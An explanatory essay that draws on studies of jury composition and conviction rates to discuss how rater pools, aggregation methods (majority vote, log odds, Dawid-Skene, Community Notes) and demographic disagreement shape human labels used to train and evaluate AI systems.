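*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010 working paper; final version 2012) avoided this problem by looking at the pool from which each jury was chosen. It studied trials for felonies (serious crimes) in two Florida counties. For each trial, a computer picked about 27 people from those who had turned up for jury duty that day, without any information about the case. The lawyers then chose six jurors and any alternates from this pool. Few Black people lived in these counties, so the pool contained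 none in 36% of trials.

If chance alone decides who is in the pool, the cases that come before all-White pools should be like those that come before mixed ones. Anwar and colleagues tested 84 possible links between the make-up of the pools and the characteristics of defendants and charges. Five were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about four. They then compared how often defendants in 712 trials were found guilty of at least one charge:

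| Jury pool | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% (100 of 124) | 66% (86 of 131) |
| At least one Black member | 71% (148 of 209) | 73% (180 of 248) |

When the jury pool was all White, the conviction rate was 15 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White ones, or 16 points after adjusting for the county, the year, and the age and sex of the people in the pool. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person. About half of this change came from fewer convictions of Black defendants, and the rest from more convictions of White ones. The gap shrank by about 17 points, but the standard error was 7, so the data are compatible with a reduction of about 3 to 31 points.

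The effect is surprisingly large, given that only about 40% of the trials with a Black person in the pool had one on the jury. Anwar and colleagues explain how someone can affect the verdict without serving. Suppose a prosecutor has six strikes and wants to remove six White people who seem likely to acquit. If the pool also includes a Black person who seems even more likely to acquit, the prosecutor may use a strike on that person and have to leave one of the six White people on the jury. They think this indirect effect probably matters a great deal, though they can't prove it with their data.

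Black people made up 3.9% of the jury pools. Six people drawn at random from such a population have a 21% chance ($1 - 0.961^6$) of including at least one Black person. For 27 people the chance is 66%, close to the 64% that Anwar and colleagues observed. The same calculation applies to raters. If a group makes up 10% of a rater pool and a developer assigns three raters at random to each reply, 73% of the replies will reach no one from that group. Two similar replies could then receive different labels only because a member of the group rated one of them.

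### Gender, and the end of unexplained strikes

Hoekstra and Street's *The Effect of Own-Gender Juries on Conviction Rates* applied similar reasoning to gender in two large Florida counties. It used chance differences in who was in the jury pool and the order in which they were considered. When the expected share of jurors of the defendant's own gender was 10 percentage points higher, the conviction rate on drug charges was 18 percentage points lower. The study found no evidence of an effect for other charges.

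On a jury of six, 10 percentage points is little more than half a person, so an effect of 18 points is extremely large. The result remains highly significant after correcting for the several kinds of charge tested. But because the effect appears only for drug charges, the estimate is likely to be too high, and a repeat with new trials would probably find a smaller effect. There is also no obvious reason why gender should matter for drug charges and not for others.

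On 1 January 2022, Arizona became the first state to abolish peremptory strikes. *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race* (Halper and Kashner, 2024) compares trials in Maricopa County, where most of the state's population lives, with trials in neighbouring New Mexico, which kept the strikes. Before the change, juries in Maricopa County were about 8 percentage points more likely to convict Hispanic defendants than others facing similar charges. Afterwards they were about 6 points less likely. The gap in New Mexico hardly changed, so Halper and Kashner estimate the effect at about 13 points, or up to 17 in other versions of the analysis.

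The researchers had no information about the jurors, so they can't say whether juries became more Hispanic or changed in some other way. They also had to infer defendants' ethnicity from their surnames. This second limitation is less serious because about 93% of defendants had names strongly associated with being Hispanic or with not being Hispanic.

As a check, Halper and Kashner looked at trials decided by a judge without a jury, where the reform should have made no difference. They found no significant change, but there were so few of these trials that the standard error was 22 points, and the check could have missed an effect larger than the one they found for juries. A more useful check is how often defendants pleaded guilty or went before a jury. Hispanic and other defendants did not begin to differ in either respect. If they had, the trials after 2022 might have involved different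 kinds of case from earlier ones.

Developers do something similar to striking jurors when they drop raters whose answers differ from the majority's or from their own. This can remove careless raters when answers are checkable, but on value questions it can change the overall result. That can happen even if the developers never look at raters' backgrounds, because people who share a background may tend to disagree with the majority on the same items.

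### Why a different verdict may not be a more accurate one

The Florida conviction rates alone can't establish that mixed pools produce more accurate verdicts, because the same drop in convictions could occur with either higher or lower accuracy. For example, if 75 of 100 defendants are guilty, and one kind of jury convicts all 75 plus six innocent people, it is right in 94 cases. A second kind convicts only 71 people, which lowers the conviction rate from 81% to 71%. If all 71 are guilty, this jury is right in 96 cases. If 61 are guilty and 10 are innocent, it is right in only 76.

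Equal conviction rates for Black and White defendants don't prove that the juries were accurate. Equal rates would be right if the evidence against both groups was equally strong on average, but Anwar and colleagues had no measure of its strength. The Arizona study, in which the gap reversed, has the same problem. Without knowing how strong the cases were, no one can tell whether the juries were fairer before or after the reform.

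The Florida data do support the narrower conclusion that at least some jurors read the evidence differently, or required more or less of it, depending on the defendant's race. Anwar and colleagues point out that if jurors of each race applied the same standard to every defendant, replacing lenient jurors with strict ones would raise conviction rates for Black and White defendants alike. Instead, one rate fell and the other rose. We can't tell from the data whether the jurors who treated defendants differently were White, Black or both.

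The conviction rates also imply a minimum rate of error. Because chance decided which pool a defendant got, the two groups of Black defendants should have been equally guilty on average. If each case has one correct verdict, then with conviction rates of 81% and 71%, the error rates of the two kinds of pool must add up to at least 10 percentage points. At least one kind of pool must therefore have led to the wrong verdict for 5% or more of its Black defendants. These limits would hold exactly only for the true conviction rates, which the 712 trials estimate imprecisely, and they don't show which kind of pool was worse.

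A case may not have a single correct verdict, because a verdict combines two judgments. Jurors estimate how likely it is that the defendant committed the crime, and they decide how likely it must be for them to convict. In Sommers's experiment, jurors put the probability at 64% on average, but only 41% voted guilty. Whether the defendant committed the crime can be checked, at least in principle, but how much doubt is reasonable is closer to a question of values. Two jurors who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about the verdict even if neither has misread the evidence.

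Raters who label a reply "dangerous" likewise combine an estimate of how likely it is to cause harm with their own view of how much risk is acceptable. If a more mixed panel labels more replies as dangerous, the developer learns that the panel's make-up matters, but not whether the new panel is better at recognising danger or only less willing to accept risk. Asking raters for the probability of harm separately from the label would help to distinguish the two.

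Anwar and colleagues propose something similar for trials: giving new readers the transcripts without any sign of the defendant's race and asking them how strong the evidence is. This would provide a common standard for comparing the cases, though it would still depend on human judgment. To find out whether a mixed group is more accurate, researchers need questions whose answers they can check against the facts.

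## Crowd judgments that can be checked against the facts

General-knowledge claims have established answers, so researchers can count how often a crowd gets them right. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people online to judge the same 1,200 claims, half of which were true. One claim was that the first handheld digital calculator was manufactured in the 1960s. Participants had 20 seconds per claim to rate how likely it was to be true, by clicking on a scale from 0% to 100%.

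The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. They then compared several ways of combining the answers:

| Method | Ratings per claim | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 62% |
| Majority vote | 10 or more | about 70% |
| Average of the percentages | 100 | about 75% |
| Average of the log odds | 50 or more | about 77% |
| Average of the log odds, corrected for each person | 50 or more | about 82% |
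| Estimating each person's reliability without known answers | 50 or more | about 83% |

If the participants' errors had been independent, a majority of 11 people with 62% accuracy would have been right on 79% of claims, and a majority of 101 on more than 99%. The actual majority's accuracy stayed near 70%, so roughly three in ten must have been claims that most people got wrong. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) found a similar problem with numerical estimates. When 119 people answered 16 common-knowledge questions, their answers were only occasionally centred on the truth.

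### Using people's stated confidence

A majority vote ignores how confident people are. Averaging their probability estimates takes confidence into account, and averaging the log odds gives people who are nearly certain much more influence. The log odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6.

Suppose three raters put the probability of a claim at 95%, 40% and 40%. The majority thinks it is probably false, but the average probability is 58%. The log odds are 2.94, −0.41 and −0.41. Converted back to probabilities, their average is 67% and their sum is 89%. Adding the log odds would be right if the raters had separate evidence and stated their confidence accurately, while averaging them would be right if the raters all had the same evidence and differed only by chance.

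In the experiment, summing people's log odds gave probabilities that were too extreme and averaging them gave ones that were too cautious, so people's evidence probably overlapped in part. As a compromise, Stinson and colleagues suggest multiplying the average log odds by the effective number of raters. For example, if the three raters provide as much information as two independent ones, doubling the average log odds gives 81%.

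People also differ in how well their stated percentages match their accuracy. The researchers used 600 claims with known answers to work out a correction for each person, then tested the corrections on the other 600. If someone's log odds are typically twice as large as their record justifies, the correction turns their 90% into 75%. Applying the same correction to everyone did not improve accuracy, so the benefit came from fitting the correction to each person.

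### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Few developers have known answers to 600 items, but in 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's reliability from the votes alone. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each rater's accuracy from how often their votes match those answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

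This works if the raters' errors are independent. Suppose Ann is right on 90% of claims, while Ben and Cal are each right on 60%, and all three do equally well on true and false claims. Ann and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 58% of claims (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). Ann and Cal also agree on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 52%.

Let each rater's edge $e$ be twice their accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. With independent errors, twice the agreement rate of two raters minus one equals the product of their edges. The three agreement rates therefore give

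$$e_A e_B = 0.16, \qquad e_A e_C = 0.16, \qquad e_B e_C = 0.04$$

$$e_A^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

Ann's edge is 0.8, so her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 60% each for Ben and Cal. This assumes that the raters do better than guessing, because an edge of −0.8 would also fit. When Ben and Cal both disagree with Ann, she is right 80% of the time, so the method correctly overrules the majority.

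Now suppose that Ben and Cal share the same misconceptions and always give the same answer, which is still right on 60% of claims. Ann agrees with each of them on 58% of claims, as before, but they agree with each other on 100%, so $e_B e_C$ is 1. The calculation then puts Ann's accuracy at 58% and theirs at 100%. The method therefore treats their shared answer as certain on every claim, though it is wrong on 40% of them. This mistake can't be detected from the votes alone, because two perfect raters and a third who was right on 58% of claims would produce the same pattern.

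The most accurate method in the table extends Dawid and Skene's idea from yes-or-no votes to percentages. It did well without known answers, so misconceptions among the 376 participants can't have been as damaging as in this example. But it also assumes that errors are independent, which made its probabilities too extreme. Modeling shared errors would require many claims rated by the same pairs of people, data that developers often lack. Stinson and colleagues instead adjusted the final probabilities using at most 100 claims with known answers. This mainly corrects how certain the crowd's verdict is and will rarely turn a wrong verdict into a right one.

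Prelec, Seung and McCoy's method can sometimes find the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose 65% say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the average prediction is 75%. "No" then gets 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%, so the method picks "no", which is correct. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg tend to realise that many others don't, which lowers the predicted share of "no" votes. The method can't help if nobody in the pool knows the right answer.

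### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

News articles are harder to score than general-knowledge claims, because an article can mislead without stating anything false. Researchers therefore usually compare the judgments of lay crowds with those of professionals. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three fact-checkers to research 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected as candidates for checking. They also recruited 1,128 Americans, who each read only the headline and opening of 20 articles.

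The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. Average ratings from crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans correlated at least as strongly with the fact-checkers' average. When people could see who had published each article, the correlation was 0.66 for the average of 22 lay ratings.

However, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* that this comparison favours the crowd. It compares the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker with only one other, whose rating contains more noise. Three ratings that correlate at 0.62 with each other are equivalent to 1.34 independent ones, so their average correlates with any other measure about 1.16 times (the square root of 1.34) as strongly as a single rating does. The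 crowd's 0.66 therefore corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, slightly below the 0.62 between fact-checkers.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They collected ratings of popular articles from low-quality sites within 72 hours of publication. According to the team's account in Tech Policy Press, *A Modest Ox* (2021), random and politically balanced crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict on fewer than 63% of articles, while a single fact-checker matched the others on 72.8%. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The articles may have been harder to judge because they were new and came from unreliable sites. Each figure also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, because the study used only 135 articles.

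### Searching separately or sharing links

Resnick and colleagues combined articles from both projects. They collected 54 lay ratings for each of 368 articles, split equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives. They scored every panel the same way, by its correlation with a journalist who was not on it. Some lay raters only read the article. Others also searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found. The rest did not search but reviewed up to four of those links.

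| | Reading only | Own search | Others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among lay raters | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between liberal and conservative panels | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Lay raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Lay raters needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Lay raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

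Raters who reviewed the same links agreed with one another most, even across political lines, but in larger panels they were less accurate than people who had searched for themselves. A single rater's judgments had a correlation of about 0.52 with a journalist's under either method. As a panel grows, its correlation approaches this figure divided by the square root of the agreement among its members, which gives a limit of about 0.77 for people who searched and 0.73 for people who reviewed links. Three journalists also reached 0.73, the limit for panels with shared links, which explains why 54 people with shared links still fell short of them.

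This is a direct example of shared information making a group more consistent but less accurate. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the common links led to correlated errors, and a shared chatbot could have the same effect. The comparison calls for caution because the search task had a harder qualifying stage, which only 28% of people passed, compared with 39% for reviewing links. The searchers may therefore have been more diligent, although individually they were no more accurate.

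Resnick and colleagues suspect that the best procedure would have raters search for themselves and also consider links found by people of other political views. The researchers paid $1 per rating when raters did research and 50 cents when they only read, but matching one journalist cost about $4 either way.

### What training gives experts in common

On average, one journalist's ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with another's, compared with 0.52 for a lay rater who had searched. Training and experience probably explain much of this difference. Two journalists together reached 0.70, and three reached 0.73. Adding journalists helped less than adding lay raters because journalists already agreed more with each other.

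Experts' agreement varies with the material. Allen and colleagues hired three fact-checkers, whose judgments had a correlation of 0.69 on non-political articles but only 0.56 on political ones. They also cite earlier studies, in which the correlation was 0.66 between FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, and as low as 0.47 in another comparison of well-known fact-checkers.

These figures are correlations between ratings, not errors, so they reflect shared knowledge as well as shared mistakes. To separate the two, researchers need answers from outside the raters' profession. If every journalist is wrong about the same 10 articles out of 100, and a lay crowd is right about all 100, the crowd scores 90 and the journalists score 100 when the answer key is another journalist's opinion.

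Resnick and colleagues describe each rating as the sum of the truth, an offset shared by a group of raters, and individual noise. Averaging removes only the noise. The average ratings from random panels of 18 lay raters who had searched correlated at 0.94, so little noise remained. The correlation between liberal and conservative panels of the same size was only 0.88, which means their offsets differed. The data can't show which side was closer to the truth, or how large the journalists' offset was.

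These studies found that shared training improves individual accuracy, but they did not establish how large experts' shared blind spots are. The general-knowledge experiment had a proper answer key but no panel of experts. A study could measure both the benefit and the blind spots by giving trained and untrained raters the same questions, with answers taken from records or later events.

### Whether political balance helps

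Allen and colleagues argue that if Democrats and Republicans are biased in opposite directions, a balanced crowd's biases will cancel out. They cancel fully only if they are similar in size. If one party's members overrate an article's accuracy by 5 points and the other's underrate it by 20, the balanced average is 7.5 points too low, which is further off than the more accurate party's own average.

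In their own data, balancing crowds by party did not raise accuracy. Crowds of 26 Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as balanced crowds did, and better than crowds of Republicans. Choosing only Democrats, or people with more political knowledge, roughly halved the number of raters needed to agree with the fact-checkers as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. In Resnick and colleagues' study, seven liberals who searched for evidence matched three journalists, while even 18 conservatives did not match two.

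Liberals may have been more accurate, or they may have shared a bias with the journalists. Two further studies suggest that accuracy did differ somewhat. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* used headlines equally favourable to the two parties, and Democrats still told true from false better. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that workers with liberal views did better, but that their stated party made no significant difference. A developer who balanced a pool by party alone might therefore not have balanced it by political views, the characteristic that affected accuracy.

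The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) describes a study that similarly found that small crowds could beat individuals, but that a crowd's demographic mix mattered far less. Political balance still offers some protection when a developer doesn't know which side will misread an item, as with the sea-ice graph. It also makes a crowd's verdict harder to dismiss as partisan.

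### Notes endorsed by people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, relies on agreement across political divisions instead of a balanced panel. Volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and others rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

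The system works out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the basic model, which predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is apart from viewpoint. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a spectrum of opinion. If both are on the same side, the product $f_u f_n$ is positive and raises the predicted rating. The main rule requires a helpfulness score $i_n$ of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5.

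In a hypothetical example, 80 raters are at −1 on the line, 20 are at +1, and all of them give a typical note 0.3. One note gets an average of 0.8 from both groups. Another gets 1 from all 80 raters and 0 from all 20, so its overall average is also 0.8. For the note that both groups like, the equation gives $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0$, so the note qualifies. The divisive note has $i_n = 0.2$ and $f_n = -0.5$, so it fails. Group size makes no difference here because $i_n$ reflects how a rater in the middle would respond.

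Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this model allows for one kind of shared error by attributing agreement among like-minded raters partly to their common viewpoint. But it can't correct a misconception that people on both sides share. If nearly everyone thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania, a note naming Harrisburg might get poor ratings from both sides unless it persuaded them to check.

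The rule also makes notes wait. X's calculation pulls $i_n$ towards zero, as if every note had about nine extra ratings with no sign of helpfulness. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, a note with $k$ ratings and an average excess of $\bar r$ over the prediction without $i_n$ gets

$$i_n = \bar r \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

The note that both groups like has an $\bar r$ of 0.5. With ten ratings its score is only 0.26, and it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. This prevents a note from being published because of a few lucky ratings, but many notes never attract enough ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the model's other conditions and found that 34% had good enough ratings but too few of them.

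X published about 11% of the notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. Earlier research that Laprevotte cites found that notes appeared on average 26 hours after the post, when about 80% of the post's engagement had usually already happened. The evidence on accuracy is more favorable. In one of the cited studies, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. That figure covers only one topic, and it doesn't show how many accurate notes X failed to publish.

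Laprevotte also tested a rule that accepts a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on several measures, as those of five notes X had already published. On past data, the rule would have added about 36,000 notes. When X showed notes to randomly selected users, 85.8% of their ratings of the added notes were favourable, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X's own rule accepted. X therefore seems to withhold many notes similar in quality to those it publishes, although users rated helpfulness, not accuracy.

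A single scale of opinion may also be too simple. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found a second division, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding it reduced errors in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third reduced them by only 0.3%. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also divided them little over institutions, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most.

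Some of the rejected notes may have been less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them. The rule would be stricter if it required agreement across both divisions and looser if it accepted agreement across either. People who disagree about politics can share an attitude to health agencies or official statistics, so agreement between left and right is weaker evidence on those topics than it appears.

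The system also depends on having enough raters on both sides. X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The typical Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%. The shortage of raters seems to explain the gap, and recruiting more Greek-speaking raters would probably do more to close it than changing the formula.

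## Crowd labels on safety and offence, where there is no agreed answer

More research can in principle settle a disagreement between fact-checkers, but not one about whether a chatbot's joke is offensive. Yet developers often handle both the same way, by collecting a few labels per item, keeping the most common one and discarding the rest.

Suppose 80% of a rater pool belongs to group X and 20% to group Y, and a reply contains a joke at Y's expense. If 10% of X and 75% of Y find it harmful, then out of 100 raters, 8 from X and 15 from Y will label it harmful. The majority label is "harmless", by 77 to 23, although three-quarters of Y disagree. A random panel of five would label it harmful about 8% of the time, and a larger panel even less often. Adding raters helps a competent crowd find a correct answer, but here it makes the majority label more likely to leave out the minority's view, which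 is then missing from the data for any model trained on those labels.

Balancing the pool doesn't solve this, because with equal numbers from X and Y, 42.5% would find the reply harmful and the label would still be "harmless". Recording the overall split is better but still ambiguous, because 23% could also mean that both groups object at the same low rate. To preserve the difference between the groups, the developer has to record the split within each one.

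*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a real exchange in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the exchange unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with only 36% of the 25 White raters. If a pool of 80% White and 20% Black raters had answered at these rates, only 43% would have called it unsafe, which is no longer a majority. Homan and colleagues picked this exchange as an illustration, and the groups were so small that the true gap between Black and White raters could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

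### How much background explains

The exchange comes from a collection, described by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) in *DICES Dataset*, of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For one part, the researchers recruited 173 raters in India and the United States and gathered 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations. For the other, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions, and the researchers kept the ratings from 104 of these raters. A "yes" to any question made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

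*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) used the 350 conversations to test whether raters agree more with their own group than with everyone else. The researchers measured agreement within each group and between its members and outsiders, then divided the first figure by the second. Both figures are corrected for chance agreement, as in Cohen's kappa. White men scored 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with others, a ratio of 1.26. Asian women scored 0.073 and 0.134, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. To see how often chance alone would produce such figures, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters.

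Neither age nor gender made a detectable difference by itself. Several combinations of race and gender did, but the data included only nine White men and nine Asian women. After correction for the number of tests, only two of this dataset's main results remained significant: the ratio for White men, and the agreement of Latine women with everyone else.

All these figures are low. Agreement among Latine women, the most cohesive group, was only 0.238, so people of the same race, gender and country still disagreed a great deal. Raw agreement, without the correction for chance, was higher. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed a larger dataset, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media comments. The differences between regions were much better established in that dataset, with ratios of 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, but agreement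 within a region never exceeded 0.143.

Homan and colleagues combined both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and about 101,000 ratings. Their statistical model gives every rater and every conversation its own baseline, so that one unusually strict rater isn't mistaken for a group difference. Race and gender again had no clear effect separately, but some combinations did. They estimated that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. A single category of "Asian women" would have averaged these opposite tendencies. They also report a strong effect of age, but their text and one of their captions give opposite directions for it.

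In this model, background and the phase of data collection together accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings. The share due to background must be smaller, because the largest differences were between phases, which used different raters and partly different conversations. A version that used only the identities of the rater and the conversation accounted for 59%. Adding background and phase raised this to 60%, so background added almost nothing once the model accounted for the individual rater.

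### From a group average to one person

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In the lynching example, guessing "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater would be correct for 32 of the 48 people. Guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be correct for 25. Knowing a rater's group improves the guesses, but one in three is still wrong.

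When the gap between groups is smaller, knowing a person's group may not help predict their judgment at all. If 30% of one group and 40% of another object to a reply, the best guess for any member of either group is that they don't object. A survey of thousands could firmly establish the 10-point gap without changing any of these guesses. Groups can therefore really differ even when group membership predicts individual judgments very poorly.

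In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 Americans would label comments for toxicity. One version learned from each rater's other labels. A second also grouped the raters by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third assigned them to random groups of the same sizes. Predictions were no better with the real groups than with the random ones. For women, the prediction score was 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

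That model already had a record of each person's judgments. Demographics might be more useful when a model has no such record, and *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,614 raters and five kinds of judgment, including the DICES safety ratings. Given a new rater's age, gender, race and education, a language model predicted that person's labels hardly better than it did from the text alone. For raters in the training data, these details helped a little, but an identification number helped far more. Most of the benefit from the demographic details came from raters with a combination that nobody else shared, so the model was apparently using the details to identify individual raters.

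Background may still matter despite these results. The safety data had only 104 raters, too few to learn much about combinations of four characteristics. The tests also averaged over all kinds of text, and background seems to matter most when the text concerns the rater's own group. Both papers cite work by Nitesh Goyal and colleagues, in which LGBTQ raters differed from others particularly on homophobic content. Similarly, the mock juries became reliably more thorough only when the defendant was Black. Developers therefore still have reason to recruit widely for items about particular groups, but demographic labels are a poor basis for guessing what an absent person would have said.

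### Asking one group about another

If a pool has few members of some group, a developer could ask the other raters what that group would think, then check their predictions against the group's own answers. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, studied such predictions for comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. American raters said whether they found a comment offensive and predicted how people with other political affiliations would answer. The table gives agreement on the same scale as before.

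| Answers compared with the party's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Other members of the party | 0.176 | 0.139 |
| Predictions by Independents | 0.183 | 0.163 |
| Predictions by the opposing party | 0.140 | 0.127 |

Independents predicted each party's answers at least as well as the party's members agreed with one another, though that agreement was low. Members of the opposing party did worse. If a developer has to use stand-ins for a party's members, Independents look like a better choice here than the opposing party, but the differences are small.

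Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting Democrats' answers (0.164) than when giving their own (0.139). They may have shared a stereotype of Democrats, though not an especially accurate one, since their predictions matched Democrats' actual answers at only 0.140. Agreement also varied with the material. Women agreed with one another less than shuffled groups did on the YouTube comments, but more on a second dataset of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

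### Raters who contradict themselves

Some variation in labels comes from individuals who change their answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two collections of ratings on 100-point scales. In one, a rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. In the other, called PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Raters' scores for equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time, but this figure comes from only three pairs of requests, which a single researcher judged to be equivalent.

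To measure inconsistency more broadly, the researchers sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13 points more harmful on average. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests.

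The 18.6% figure may overstate the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The paper's appendix compares simulated panels of five drawn from all raters with panels drawn from only half of them. The label flipped for 17 requests when the panels came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, removing the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of labels. Removing half the raters at random would also flip some labels.

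Among 97 raters, characteristics such as race, gender, age, education, income and politics explained almost none of the inconsistency, though small effects remain possible. A developer who filtered out inconsistent raters would therefore be unlikely to remove one demographic group in particular, but would remove many of the more permissive raters. Some of these raters may have been careful, because a person who distinguishes mild from serious requests within the same theme gives more varied scores and so appears less consistent.

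Other quality checks may affect groups less evenly. DICES began with 61 men and 62 women rating the 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues removed 14 of the men and 5 of the women for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers. Homan and colleagues list unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one of the warning signs. This is awkward for a dataset meant to preserve disagreement, although the researchers reviewed each case by hand before excluding anyone.

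Repeating a few items is a fairer check because it compares raters' answers with their own earlier ones instead of with the majority's. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, preferably in a later session. Repeating 5% adds about 5% to the cost.

### Asking for an opinion or imposing a standard

Developers can ask raters whether they personally find a comment offensive, or give them a rule, such as labelling any insult to a public figure or their family as offensive. One of the YouTube comments proposed sending Donald Trump and his "deranged softy sons" to Iran. When asked for their own view, 91% of women and 75% of men called it offensive. Under the rule, nearly every careful rater would have to label it offensive.

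Raters given an imposed standard should therefore agree more, and any remaining disagreement suggests carelessness or an unclear rule. But their agreement doesn't show how many people take offence, because each rater only checks whether the comment breaks a rule that reflects its writer's opinion. Asking raters for their own views produces less agreement, and the developer must then separate real differences of opinion from mistakes and misunderstandings.

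Misunderstandings are hard to spot when each rater is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. All three could pass a test that checks consistency by repeating items. A developer can reduce this problem by defining the word while leaving the verdict to the rater.

Different standards may also explain why experts and the crowd often disagreed in DICES. The company's safety specialists, who write guidelines for raters, labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", even though one "yes" out of 16 questions was enough to make a crowd rater's verdict "unsafe". The crowd was wrong in these cases if the developer wants to apply company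 policy, but its labels are more useful than the experts' for learning what the public considers unsafe.

Experts in the same profession don't necessarily share a standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and their disagreements matched differences between clinical frameworks. Three people can't represent a whole profession, however.

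### Letting the user choose the jury

A developer who has kept each rater's labels can decide later whose views count. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a way to do this called jury learning, which Orlikowski and colleagues outline in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. A model learns from individual raters' labels to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The user then selects a jury, and the system combines its members' predicted judgments.

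The user's choice of jury members can decide the verdict on the joke at Y's expense. A 12-person jury with six members from each group would include, on average, about five people who find the joke harmful. A jury with three from X and nine from Y would include about seven, which is a majority.

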